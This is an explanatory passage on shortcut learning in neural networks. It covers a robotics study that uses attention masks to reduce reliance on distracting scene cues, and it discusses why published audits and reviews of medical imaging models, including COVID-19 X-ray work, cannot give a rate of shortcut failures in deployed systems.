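Robots that learn from demonstrations can also come to depend on the scene around a task. Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, studied large pretrained models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. When they fine-tuned a model on a new task, they added a penalty if its attention differed from a mask covering the robot and the relevant objects. The mask is used only during training. On a real robot arm, they tested five tasks, such as assembling a drawer and folding cloth, 30 times each in familiar scenes and 30 times in scenes with distractions such as unused furniture parts. With ordinary fine-tuning, average success fell from 60% in familiar scenes to 27% in changed ones. With the masks, it fell from 69% to 53%. The masks also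 helped all four models the team tested in simulation. These tests support the method for cluttered scenes, but they are weaker evidence that a shortcut caused the original failures, because most of the distracting objects were new to the robot, which is a diversity shift. The closest case to a learned correlation is a cabinet door that was always closed in training. Opening it cut success from 63% to 23% without the masks and from 70% to 53% with them. The tests with distractions also don't show whether the masks help when the lighting or camera angle changes.

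### How common the problem is in deployed systems

These cases show that networks trained by ordinary methods can use markers, scanners and other diseases as cues. They can't be used to estimate how many systems in hospitals or factories do so, because the researchers did not randomly sample such systems. Zech and colleagues simulated a screening task, DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt research models, and Cooke and colleagues tested four publicly available models.

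Selective publication makes the sample even less representative. Suppose 1,000 systems are in use, 100 of them rely on a harmful shortcut, and someone audits them all. If auditors publish half of the failures and 5% of the passes, readers will see 50 failures and 45 passes, a failure rate of 53% when the true rate is 10%. The bias can also run the other way. If companies do the audits and publish half of the passes and 5% of the failures, readers will see 450 passes and 5 failures, a failure rate of about 1%.

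The COVID-19 literature gives some idea of how widespread shortcut learning is among research models, but it doesn't give a rate. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites a systematic review that found a lack of clinically viable imaging models a year into the pandemic, and names shortcut learning as a major reason. A review like this covers models described in papers, which may differ from the products hospitals bought.

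The risk also varies between datasets. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks called shortcut detectives to check whether image sharpness or contrast could separate X-rays with COVID-19 from those without it. Both could in COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but neither could in three datasets curated by medical professionals. The negative results cover only the properties tested, so those three datasets could still contain another cue, such as a marker or the patient's position. Estimating the risk in deployed systems would require a random sample of products in use, the same tests for each, and publication of every result.
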